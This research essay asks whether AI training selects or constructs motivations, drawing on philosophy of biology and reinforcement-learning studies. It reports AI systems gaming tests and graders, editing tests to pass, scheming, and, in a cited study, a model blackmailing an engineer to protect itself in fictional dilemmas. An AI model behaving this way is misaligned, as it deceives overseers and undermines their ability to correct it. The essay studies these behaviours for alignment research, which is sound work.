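In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober illustrates the difference with a room full of children who all read at the level expected of eight-year-olds. If the school admits only children who already read that well, the entrance test explains why everyone in the room is a good reader. It doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can read, because he could read before he took the test. We need to know who taught him to explain that.

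Suppose a second school admits any child, and a teacher brings each one up to the reading standard. To explain why everyone in the room meets the standard, we combine the explanations for the individual children. A visitor who came once, at the end of the year, couldn't tell the two schools apart, but could do so easily with a record of how well each child read before the school opened.

To apply the example to training, we have to decide what corresponds to a child. Sober's textbook shows why this matters with two lizards that have different genes, one of which grows fat while the other grows thin. The fat lizard's genes are now in more cells, but nothing has evolved, because biologists count lizards and not cells. A drive that gains influence seems similar to the fat lizard, since the network still has the same number of drives. Someone who calls the change selection has to count something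 else, such as the attempts that each drive leads, or argue that influence can replace a count of individuals.

### Does gradient descent teach?

The argument that gradient descent is more like the teacher than the entrance test has three premises:

1. Training edits a single network. It doesn't admit some networks and turn others away.
2. The edits are directed, because the training program calculates which way to change each weight.
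3. What a drive aims at shifts as the drive grows.

If all three are true, the drives in a finished model come from something like development, and "selection" is at best a loose way of saying that reward shaped them.

An ordinary training run involves a single network, which rules out selection among networks during the run but not selection among the parts of that network. The immune system, for example, belongs to one body and works by selection among its cells.

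Directed change is a more serious problem, since biologists usually say that mutations are random, meaning that they don't arise because they would be useful. But Godfrey-Smith holds in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that directed variation doesn't rule out selection, though it may leave selection with less to explain.

We can roughly measure how much selection contributes. Suppose there are ten ways to approach a bug, and only one earns reward. If the model starts by trying all ten equally often and ends up always using the rewarded one, selection has made that approach ten times as common. If pre-training already led the model to use it nine times out of ten, selection makes it only about 1.1 times as common. In bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, selection contributes 3.3 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The final behaviour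 is the same in both cases, but pre-training explains nearly all of it in the second.

Selection is a fair description of the model's attempts, which vary and are then tested, but not of the updates. A useful mutation is still tested after it appears, whereas the training program calculates an update from earlier tests and applies it without checking whether the network has improved. This seems much more like a teacher correcting a sentence than an examiner rejecting a candidate.

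Randomness alone isn't enough for selection. In the discussion under *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), one reader compares gradient descent to the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction, and it swims straight for longer when there is more food around. This trial and error works, but there is only one bacterium throughout, and only its position changes. The change is therefore transformational even though it is random. Variational change can likewise be directed.

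That leaves the premise about content, which matters most. In the simplified model where drives cast votes for or against copying, each drive always voted the same way and only its strength changed. Suppose instead that training can change the vote as well. A drive with strength $w$ and vote $c$ contributes $wc$ to the case for copying, where a vote of $+1$ is firmly in favour and $-1$ is firmly against. Let $g$ be how steeply reward rises as the case for copying gets stronger. An update with learning rate $\alpha$ then gives

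$$\Delta w = \alpha g\,c, \qquad \Delta c = \alpha g\,w.$$

So the strength and the vote each change in proportion to the other. Suppose the tests reward copying, $\alpha g$ stays at 0.1, and the intended-task drive starts with a vote of $-1$.

If the drive is weak, with a strength of 0.1, one update reduces its strength to zero but moves its vote only from $-1$ to $-0.99$. This is selection, or at least culling, because the drive disappears almost unaltered. If the drive is strong, with a strength of 3, four updates move its vote from $-1$ to about $+0.15$ and reduce its strength by less than 8 per cent. The drive is then nearly as influential as before but favours copying, and no rival has gained anything.

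In this simple model, training removes weak drives and re-teaches strong ones, so the same update rule can select in one case and teach in another.

A real drive may be harder to change through training, because its content is spread across many weights, and training on other tasks may keep those weights from changing. If the agent's concept of a genuine repair also helps it answer users' questions, updates from those conversations will counteract updates that would change the concept to mean whatever passes the tests.

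### Whether selection explains where traits come from

Sober concluded from cases like the classroom that natural selection can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why any particular giraffe has a long neck. Philosophers call this the negative view.

Karen Neander objected in 1988 that Sober's view treats selection as only a sieve, when selection also helps create new traits by making useful steps common enough to build on. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, agrees that selection is more than a sieve but finds nothing in Sober's reasoning that treats it as only that. Selection may help a new kind of trait arise in a population even if each individual gets the trait from its parents. If so, Neander and Sober were partly answering different questions.

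Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out Sober's argument about individuals with an example. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, which also have G. Another has trait B and leaves none. If selection had favoured B instead, the two offspring would either never have existed or would still have had G. No change in selection would have given those same offspring B, so Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B.

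Birch thinks this is a bad test of explanation. Suppose you can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Either problem alone would have stopped you, so by Sober's test neither explains why you are not in Paris. Similarly, if pale moths nearly always die before breeding, a dark moth's parents would have had no offspring had they been pale. The test then implies that the parents' genes don't help to explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

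Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. You construct the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens, then look at which actual events you had to change. Birch argues that selection can be one of those events.

Helgeson's own objection is that Sober's opponents have not worked out what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as a real one. Sober's defenders already have a rule that the same individual must have the same parents. In everyday life we judge this by continuity. Someone who says "I could have finished the race if I had trained harder" is imagining a life that branched off from their real one before the race. An imagined organism whose ancestors lived differently for a hundred generations has no such connection to any real organism.

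Like the runner, a network in training persists through every update, so it makes sense to ask what the same network would be like if the rewards had been different. Even on Sober's strict view, then, selection among drives could explain why a particular network games its tests. There may be biological parallels. Cheng argues in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* that the negative view is false as a universal claim. One of Cheng's counterexamples is horizontal gene transfer, in which a living bacterium takes up genes from others. If selection had made different genes common nearby, the same bacterium might have taken up those instead.

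But Sober's point still applies to the drives. If reward strengthens the training-gaming drive without altering it, the rewards explain why this drive dominates the network, but not why it aims at reward. Similarly, the entrance test doesn't explain why Sam can read. We would have to look for the explanation of the drive's aim in pre-training, or in earlier updates that built the drive.

Birch has a further reason for wanting selection to explain the traits of individuals. A biologist might know everything about how a chameleon grows its long, sticky tongue and still be amazed when the newly hatched animal climbs a tree and catches an insect, because the process of growth doesn't explain why the tongue is so well suited to catching insects. This reason doesn't apply to training. Every reinforcement learning update uses the grader's scores, so a complete record of how the network changed would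 explain why its behaviour suits the grader so well. In the same way, a description of a pupil's spelling lessons is enough to explain why the pupil spells well.

### Antibodies, rewards and nerve cells

Scientists have argued several times over whether processes inside a single organism work by selection or by instruction. *Selection Type Theories* (Darden, 1989) drew an abstract description of selection from evolutionary biology and used it to analyse theories of antibody production and higher brain function.

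In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed a teaching theory of antibodies, in which an invading substance serves as a mould and a flexible antibody folds itself around it. In Burnet's later theory, the invader only causes cells that already make a fitting antibody to multiply. Only Burnet's theory predicts that an antibody will still fit its target after it unfolds and refolds without the invader present. In 1964 Edgar Haber unfolded fragments of antibodies and let them refold on their own, and they recovered their ability to bind their target, so the antibody must already have contained the information about its shape.

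The antibody response is selection by almost anyone's standards, because the successful cells copy themselves by dividing. They also mutate as they divide, and the body keeps the descendants that bind better, which is why antibodies improve in the weeks after an infection. A neural network has nothing like these dividing cells, but researchers can apply a rough counterpart of Haber's method by removing the supposed source of a trait and checking whether the trait is there anyway. If reinforcement learning only selects among drives, they should be able to find those drives in the model before reinforcement learning starts.

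Learning by reward more closely resembles what happens to the coding agent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1981 that it is a kind of selection. A hungry rat in a cage does many things, and if pressing a lever brings food, it presses the lever more. Skinner also knew how to produce behaviour that the rat had never shown. If a trainer rewards only the harder presses, the rat soon presses harder than it ever did at first, and the trainer can then raise the standard again.

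In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) tried to give one definition of selection that covers evolution, immunity and reward learning. They defined it as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some things to replicate more than others. Reward learning fits the replication part of this definition poorly, because a lever press leaves no copy of itself, only a nervous system that is now more likely to produce another press. Hull and colleagues also say little about the stimuli that come before a behaviour, although a trained pigeon may peck only when a light is green. A coding agent's habits similarly depend on the prompt, so it would be a mistake to count "copies a fix" as one behaviour with one level of success.

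In *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, a commentary on their article, Heschl (2001) argues that the word "selection" should be kept for living organisms that spread or disappear because they reproduce at different rates. Heschl describes reward learning as largely nonrandom reorganisation inside one animal. The restriction to living organisms is too narrow, since it excludes even Spiegelman's RNA. But the contrast between spreading and reorganising is good, and an update to a network looks like reorganising.

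CuriousApe11 reaches a similar view starting from machine learning. Natural selection produced the brain's structure and its rules for learning. Gradient descent is a rule for learning, so we should compare it with how a brain learns during one lifetime. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether selection is involved, because the brain might itself learn by selection among groups of nerve cells.

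Gerald Edelman, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, thought it was. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), he proposed that early development gives the brain many varied groups of nerve cells, and that experience then strengthens the connections of those that respond well. The groups don't copy themselves, and in this respect they resemble drives more than antibody-producing cells do.

Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle replied in 1996 that the nervous system develops mostly by growth. If experience worked mainly by selection, one would expect a surplus of connections that later shrinks. They argued that although a nerve fibre may give up its connections to some cells, it makes more on the cells it keeps, so circuits become more elaborate overall. Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski went further in 1997, arguing that activity in the brain guides where nerve cells grow new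 branches. On their account, experience helps to build the circuits that represent the world, so the right circuit doesn't have to exist beforehand.

Pruning does happen in the brain, since the density of connections in parts of the human cortex peaks in early childhood and then falls. So growth and loss occur together, and the dispute is about which of them explains what the brain ends up able to do.

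Counting connections can't show whether training an artificial network selects or constructs, because the number of connections normally stays fixed during training. Quartz and Sejnowski's more general point, that a learner able to build new things isn't limited to choosing among those it already has, also applies to artificial networks. Gradient descent can clearly build, since networks that start with random weights learn to play Go.

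### Chiselling and small steps

Alex Turner made an influential version of the construction argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes an agent's computations, as a chisel shapes stone, and that the agent need not have any notion of reward. Many people had assumed that an agent trained with reward would come to want it. If picking up litter earns reward, the agent acquires computations that lead it to do so, such as one that makes it reach for litter it sees nearby.

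Turner's chisel metaphor suggests construction, in which training reshapes a single model and each change depends on the ones before. But Turner's example of a litter-grabbing computation fits selection equally well, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses it to illustrate a pattern that gains influence when it leads to reward. The two views differ only on how the first crude version of the computation arose and how much training then changed it. Turner's main conclusion, that an agent need not want what shaped it, holds on both views, because something can be selected without representing the selection criterion, just as a gene for long legs doesn't represent fitness.

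Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a problem for anyone who thinks training will turn an ordinary motivation into a schemer's. Gradient descent works in small steps, each in a direction that locally increases reward. Even if a schemer would earn more reward than the present model, training can reach it only through a series of small changes that each increase reward.

Suppose a model cares mostly about the near future, and gaming its training would serve its goals only through an event 100 days later. Suppose also that it weights an event $t$ days away by $e^{-t/T}$, where $T$ is its horizon in days. The event's weight is then about 0.00005 with a horizon of 10 days and about 0.14 with a horizon of 50 days. Extending the horizon by one day adds about 80 times as much weight at 50 days as at 10. If the push towards a longer horizon depends on this weight, a short-sighted model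 gets hardly any push, even if a far-sighted one would do very well.

Biologists face the same problem in explaining how eyes evolved, and they solve it by describing intermediate stages, such as a patch of light-sensitive cells, that were useful in themselves. An account in which gradient descent gradually builds a schemer also needs useful intermediate stages. Selection avoids this need if pre-training has already supplied a character with long-term plans, because later training then only has to make that character more influential.

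The chisel metaphor and the small steps of training both suggest that the outcome will depend on the route. This path dependence is separate from construction, though people often treat it as a sign of it. Construction can reach the same result by different routes, as when a good teacher brings every pupil to the same standard. Selection can also be path dependent, since a population that begins with two equally fit versions of a gene may end up with whichever one happened to get ahead. So if two training runs used the same tasks in a different order and produced different drives, that result would undermine forecasts based on rewards alone, but it wouldn't show whether the drives had been selected or built.

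### How a selectionist can reply

The best reply is that the forecasts depend less on the mechanism than critics suppose. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that powerful AIs will be good at causing things through their behaviour, so we should expect them to contain patterns whose behaviour causes those patterns to be selected. The argument works just as well if gradient descent builds the patterns, as long as training continues until no available change would earn more reward. Similarly, a school can fill a class with good readers by using an entrance test or by teaching, and someone who only wants to predict the reading scores doesn't need to know which it did.

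But that is a large proviso, because Mallen and Shlegeris themselves don't expect training to make behaviour optimal. If training stops early, selection leaves a mixture of drives, some of them unchanged from the start, while teaching leaves drives partway between one aim and another. These intermediate drives may not match any motivation that a forecaster thought to compare.

Mallen and Shlegeris also argue that training favours general patterns, and they compare this to how language models learn. Training on a passage strengthens the model's memory of those exact words, but also any general rule that helps to predict them. Training strengthens the rule more often because it applies to many passages, while the memory applies to only one. Similarly, if gaming the tests helps in a thousand kinds of task and some narrow habit helps in one, training strengthens the training-gaming drive far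 more often. This is a good reason to worry about general drives, but it is not evidence for selection, because repeated training can build a new drive as well as spread an existing one.

Evidence that different drives coexist in one network would be more relevant. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that is motivated to cheat when it writes code but behaves well in conversation. Evidently, training on one kind of task doesn't always change how a model behaves on others. Still, different prompts bring out the two tendencies, so they may never compete, and each could be shaped by separate training.

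Mallen and Shlegeris expect their model to be of little use if companies can eventually use huge numbers of AIs to design a new AI's motivations in fine detail. Those motivations would then be literally constructed, and the outcome would depend on what the designers decide.

### Building first and selecting later

There is a good case that training both constructs motivations and selects among them. A network starts with random weights, which contain nothing worth calling a motivation, so training has to construct the first ones. Pre-training seems to do much of this construction, since it leaves the network able to imitate people with many different aims. Reinforcement learning then starts with a variety of motivations, and it may mostly change how much influence each one has.

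Mallen and Shlegeris offer some support for this mixed view. They observe that the behaviour of current models still depends a good deal on pre-training, even after reinforcement learning, and they expect this influence to shrink as developers optimise behaviour harder. So the balance between selecting and building motivations probably depends on the length of the reinforcement learning run. A short run can do little except strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, whereas a long one has time to create new ones.

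Reinforcement learning can continue to construct motivations as well as select among them. In the model with strengths and votes, a drive's existing strength determines whether an update eliminates it or changes its goal. Pre-training would leave many weak drives and a few strong ones. Reinforcement learning would select among the weak drives while gradually changing the goals of the strong ones.

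This makes some difference to what developers should do. Even if the mixed view is right, giving the model a strong intended-task drive before reinforcement learning may not be enough. That drive may well win, but if some of the tests reward copying, it may win by coming to favour copying, perhaps with the agent still representing this as what its developers want. No training-gaming drive would be growing in that case, so the agent would show no sign of one.

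To preserve the drive's original aim, developers would need to include tasks throughout reinforcement learning on which that aim earns more reward than the altered one, such as bugs for which the published fix is wrong and the tests are good enough to show it. They would also have to check the drive's aim at each checkpoint, because measuring how often the drive leads the agent's attempts would not detect the change.

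## Experiments on amplification, competition and change in networks

Selection and construction lead to different predictions about what researchers should find in a network.

| Where to look | If training selects | If training constructs |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | It already shows the behaviour, if researchers sample it often enough | It almost never shows the behaviour, though it may have the skills needed |
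| Inside the network | Rivals have mostly separate parts, which keep their functions | Rivals share parts, and some parts change their function |
| New situations | A drive has the same aim late in training as it had early on | The aim has changed |

Most experiments so far are about skills and strategies. They provide a good deal of evidence about the first two rows and very little about the third.

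### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each of them many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

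$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

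Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 26 per cent, and its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

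Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved, at least one attempt contained a valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The pattern also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

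This is what selection among existing approaches would look like. If every possible output counted as a member of the population, any improvement would be selection by definition. Pass@k avoids this problem by testing whether the base model produces a solution within a practical number of attempts.

The main challenge came from ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning runs. Its developers argued in 2025 that such runs let a model solve problems that its base model fails to solve even after many attempts. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but its gains levelled off on others.

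Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Four of the team had also co-written the ProRL paper, so this wasn't a hostile test. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed 175 that its base model did. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96 per cent of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its base model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. So ProRL extended the range of problems the model could solve in some areas, but narrowed it more in others.

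A model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a chance of success below about 0.3 per cent, but not necessarily zero. A long training run with 16 attempts at each prompt in every batch could still find a solution that rare.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices that make a trained model better. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words), the researchers used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. On 120 problems from a school mathematics competition, the base model's success rate rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, closing 90.5 per cent of the gap to the trained model's 19.3 per cent. Only making the base model start with the word "Alright",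 as the trained model always did, closed 35 per cent of the gap.

The base model evidently had most of the mathematics already, but training did more than make its most likely choices even likelier. When Zhang and colleagues used a method that favours answers the base model already gives a high probability, its results on these problems did not consistently improve. This isn't evidence against selection by reward, which can make an uncommon choice common. The borrowed words also don't show whether the trained model's ability to pick the right moment was new. A few of them can redirect everything that follows, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

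*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the coding agent, using agents that work by typing commands. Another language model checked each attempt for 60 skills. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and pairs of skills that had tended to occur together still did (a correlation of 0.83). This favours selection and recombination of existing skills, but the list of 60 was fixed in advance, so the check would have missed a wholly new skill.

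### New procedures from old parts

Amplifying the steps of a solution can produce whole solutions that the base model almost never produced. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right in about one of every 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 60 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar account, in which reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks the model can already do and thereby produces chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Whether this counts as selection or as something new depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions.

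Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, made the question easier to study by controlling everything the model learned. They trained a small network from scratch on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the correct single letter, without checking whether the intermediate steps were valid. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the network was allowed, so it had to find shortcuts. With the two rules above, a valid shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

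On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base network solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The network first got better at the single rules. Shortcuts that combined several rules in sequence began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the single rules at around 12,500. By the end, most uses of shortcuts involved ones that had appeared at earlier checkpoints.

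This is the best evidence here for construction, because the researchers knew exactly what pre-training contained and these shortcuts weren't in it. The next stage looks more like selection, because successful shortcuts spread and the network kept reusing them. Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the network's written steps but didn't trace the mechanisms behind them, so their results don't show whether each shortcut had its own circuit.

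Pre-training contained no shortcuts, but the network discovered them readily only if pre-training had included many shortening steps in a row. A network pre-trained on about as many shortening steps in total, but in shorter runs, did much worse. The equivalent for drives would be a base model that has no training-gaming drive but has habits that reinforcement learning can easily combine into one.

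The result also holds in a larger model, on a task more meaningful than predicting letters. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one element at a time, then rewarded it for correct final answers. They tested it on problems too long for that method, at four levels with 40 problems each. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4. The version before reinforcement learning rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

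Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides disagree because they start from models in different states. If the base model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first. But in Qu's experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints that could carry out every step reliably still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. They began to improve after they were given a modest number of worked examples.

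Earlier training can also affect the outcome of reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint from pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. When the same checkpoint was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

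Qu's account seems right, and with some care it can be applied to drives. If a base model occasionally games its tests, training can already select for that behavior. A model that only knows what tests are and how people cheat on them is an intermediate case, in which training may or may not combine that knowledge into gaming tests.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Work on grokking raised the question of whether rival mechanisms inside a network are separate units. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In 2023 some researchers explained the delay as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit forms more slowly but eventually wins because it can do the same job with smaller weights, which sounds a lot like selection between two units.

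Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a similar competition and found that the competing strategies shared parts. Their network had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the input. It received two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to give the third character's label. The network could find the matching character and copy its label, which I call the context strategy. It could also use the label it had learned for that kind of character in training, choosing it from the two shown, which I call the memory strategy.

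To find out which strategy determined the network's answers, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels, so that the context strategy would give the swapped label and the memory strategy would give the one from training. The context strategy appeared first and dominated for a while. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples the balance shifted, and by the end the memory strategy dominated. Judging by the answers alone, the memory strategy would seem to have outcompeted the context strategy.

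Both strategies used the network's second layer to copy a label to the output, and that layer hardly changed during the takeover. The first layer did change, as heads that had attended to the preceding item came to attend to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging weights between checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the network behaved almost as it had before, except at checkpoints from the very beginning of training. When they held the first layer fixed as it was at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stayed roughly the same as at that checkpoint.

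The two strategies also helped each other. A new network trained on data that only the context strategy could solve was stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly if it was given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the memory strategy. In a stricter test, the second layer came from a network whose training data had never allowed the context strategy. That layer still helped if it was taken about 10 to 32 million examples into training, but not if it was taken much earlier or later.

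Singh and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with a small mathematical model. In slightly condensed form, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = (C+\mu)\,M + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{a}\|^2\|\mathbf{d}\|^2.$$

$C$ and $M$ are the errors of the context and memory strategies. $C$ depends on a list of numbers $\mathbf{a}$, $M$ depends on a separate list $\mathbf{d}$, and both depend on two more lists that they share. The last term adds a penalty when $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are both large, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The context strategy is quicker to learn because $\mathbf{a}$ is shorter. But if $\mu$ is above zero, a perfect context strategy still leaves an error of $\mu M$, so training keeps improving the memory strategy, and the last term then pushes $\mathbf{a}$ back to zero.

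If $\mu$ is zero, the quicker strategy should last. To reproduce this in a real network, Singh and colleagues made the context strategy easier to carry out by showing the network exactly the same image twice, once with its label and once without. The context strategy then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer network.

The experiment supports a mixture of the two views. The strategies compete, and each is recognisable by its answers, as selection requires. But the winning strategy came to use components that the losing one had used, and some of the heads changed function. This goes further than the earlier example of two drives that share weights, because one strategy's growth made the other possible. The network was very small and learned from correct answers rather than rewards, so the coding agent's drives may be either more or less separate than these strategies.

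### Do motivations carry over?

None of these experiments shows why a model acts as it does. Far fewer experiments put a model in situations where different motives would lead to different actions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. The model did so in 22 per cent of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its choice in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

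They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

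A habit of refusing blackmail wouldn't carry over from giving advice to taking actions, so the training must have affected something more general. It may have strengthened a decent character that pre-training had supplied, or it may have given the model's character values it lacked. Kutasov and colleagues lean towards the first possibility in explaining the original misbehaviour. They think Claude treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how AIs in stories behave. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the network contained several characters and that safety training had mostly affected one of them.

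The improvements also lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so they pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A harder test would be whether the values survive thousands of updates on faulty coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

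### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring the training-gaming drive. In the promise-breaking test, the late o3 checkpoint was much more responsive to its grader than the early one. They also ran a larger experiment on coding style. They taught copies of four o3 checkpoints that the grader preferred one style, such as double quotation marks, while users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law preferred the alternative. They taught other copies the reverse. Nobody has much reason to care about quotation marks for their own sake, so if a model's style follows the grader's supposed preference, that is evidence of whom it is trying to satisfy.

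Averaged over 14 coding task sets, the grader's pull grew between the early and late checkpoints. The pull of the other authorities against one another changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern as the promise-breaking test.

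Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Editing a test file doesn't require following a grader's taste in style, so the training apparently had a broader effect than teaching the models to edit tests, at least in the first model.

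The rise from 33 to 86 could mean that an existing drive gained influence, or that training turned a general wish to do what is expected into a wish to please the grader. The starting figure and the 16-point gap at the early o3 checkpoint are consistent with both explanations. That checkpoint had also already been through some reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the model was like after pre-training alone.

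Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model internally distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore affected what the model did, although a model can keep track of its grader without wanting to please it.

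The spread from cheating to sabotage in Claude is a further sign that several dispositions can move together.

### An experiment that would decide

To tell selection from construction, researchers could extend the removal test described earlier and follow one drive through a whole training run. Singh and colleagues' exchange of weights between checkpoints is a good model for this, and Højmark and colleagues' invented documents could supply situations in which the drives disagree. The experiment might go as follows:

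1. Take a small open model and make two copies. Train one until it has a weak training-gaming drive and a strong intended-task drive, and leave the other as it is.
2. Give both copies the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some with faulty tests, and save a checkpoint every few hundred updates.
3. Apply the removal test to the training-gaming drive at each checkpoint.
4. Put the drive's parts from an early checkpoint into a later network, and see whether they still have the same effect.
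5. Repeat the training with perfect tests, to find out how much the drive changes when cheating earns nothing.

For each situation $s$ and checkpoint $t$, let $\delta_t(s)$ be the model's probability of copying a published fix with the drive in place, minus the probability without it. The overall size of these differences measures the drive's influence, and their pattern measures its content. To compare the patterns at two checkpoints, one can use the cosine similarity,

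$$\frac{\sum_s \delta_1(s)\,\delta_2(s)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \delta_1(s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \delta_2(s)^2}},$$

which is 1 if the patterns are the same apart from their size.

Suppose a drive's effect on copying is measured in three situations. In the first, nobody is checking for copied fixes. In the second, the developers check and give copies no reward, but the model already avoids copying for other reasons. In the third, the developers say that copying is fine but the grader rejects it. Early in training, the drive changes the probability of copying by 0.10, 0 and −0.05. If the changes are later 0.40, 0 and −0.20, the drive has four times as much influence and the similarity is 1, as expected under selection. If they are 0.40, 0 and +0.20, its influence has also grown fourfold, but the similarity is only 0.6. The drive now makes copying more likely where the developers approve and the grader doesn't,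 so it can no longer be a drive for reward. Testing only the first situation would not reveal this difference.

The untouched copy of the model would show whether training can build the drive without a planted one to start from. If researchers find a training-gaming drive in that copy before reinforcement learning, they could delete it and then train the model. If the drive returned almost as fast as it grows in an intact copy, that would be strong evidence that training constructs it, provided the deletion was thorough. If it returned much more slowly or not at all, its presence at the start was important. Researchers should also delete an unrelated part of similar size from another copy, to check whether damage alone slows learning.

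The results could still be misleading. Where both drives favour the same action, the researchers would have to remove them together as well as separately. Old parts might fail in a later network only because the rest of the network has changed. Transplanting a skill that has stayed the same would show how often this happens. Planted drives may also be shallower than natural ones, a concern that Højmark and colleagues raise about their own specially trained models.

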